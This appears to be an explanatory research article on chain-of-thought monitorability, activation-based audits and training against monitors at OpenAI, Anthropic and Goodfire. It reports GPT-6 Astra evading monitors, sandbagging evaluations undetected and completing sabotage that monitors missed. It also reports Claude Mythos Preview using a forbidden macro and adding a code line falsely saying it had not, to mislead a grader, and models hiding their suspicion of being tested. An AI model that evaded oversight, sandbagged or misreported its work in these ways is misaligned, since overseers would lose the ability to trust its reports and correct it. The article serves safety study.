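Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once. According to Redwood Research's summary of Anthropic's own account, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Both companies reported these failures themselves, but only after they had trained several models, so a stated policy is weak evidence of what happened in any particular training run.

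### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI had found that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor. It had warned that this could change if models learned to control their reasoning when they knew someone was watching. When it released Astra, it reported that monitorability had fallen.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports the system card's scores for this control as 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

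OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, but *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the system card as reporting decreases on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations too.

OpenAI considers its model Astra better aligned overall than Sol. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, however, a model that revealed less in its chain of thought would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

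The overview doesn't give a cause for the decline, so it isn't evidence that a grader taught Astra to hide its reasoning. Astra's design may have contributed. It uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so allows more computation before the model writes a token. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more cautious, and worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. If that happened, developers could lose the chain of thought as a held-out monitor without training against it.

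OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought, and it already reads activations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company's expanded monitoring combines activation classifiers with automated investigators, which follow a model's reasoning and tool use in real time. The article describes the classifiers as monitors and doesn't mention using them as a training signal.

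### Activation descriptions in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary words, in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Independent evidence was especially useful for this model because some of its reasoning had been exposed to the reward signal during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the descriptions as an audit tool and don't report training Claude on them.

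In one case from the audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that rather than the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the next token, also indicated that the model had relied on its own earlier answer.

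In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Its text didn't explain why, but the descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about a grader and regarded the line as a way to mislead it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed this motive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, where a model suspects that someone is testing it. They applied the tool to 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if any of the resulting descriptions showed this suspicion. They counted more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. The tool also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary internal coding work, both about designing evaluations. The measured rate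 usually fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered them away from it.

Anthropic ran these checks itself. No one can directly observe what the model believed, and the researchers don't treat the rates as calibrated. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Anthropic has released the training code and autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method on those models, as Dingeto did, but they can't repeat the Claude audits without access to Claude's activations.

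Compute also limits what developers can do with this tool. It writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so the researchers consider it infeasible to use on every token of a full-scale reinforcement learning run. They think probes and sparse autoencoders might work at that scale. Developers could still train on a small sample of descriptions, but for now the readouts that need the least compute are also the easiest to put into a reward.

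### Goodfire's Silico

Goodfire sells tools for this kind of training. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico as a platform for intentional model design, where an AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire built the platform for its own research and then decided to sell it for $1,000 a month. The company has described reproducing its probe-based rewards in Silico, which led critics to accuse it again of using "the most forbidden technique."

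Goodfire says it uses such a platform with customers for both interpretable training and monitoring during use. A customer who does both needs to track which readouts were used in training and which are still held out.

Goodfire's marketing relies on the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues. Goodfire's *Large Language Models* advertises the headline figure of 58 percent, most of which depends on running the probes alongside the trained model. Goodfire also reports that the probe still works as a monitor after training, but the reward probes in that experiment read a frozen copy of the model. A customer who trains on a harder task, with rewards from a probe that reads the model being trained, would need to test again whether the probe still works as a monitor.

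The largest AI companies still seem to do little or no training against detectors that read a model's activations, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026). This is an outside researcher's assessment of their usual practice rather than a disclosure by the companies, and outsiders cannot confirm it directly. Even OpenAI needed an automated search of its own past runs to discover that its graders had been reading the chain of thought.
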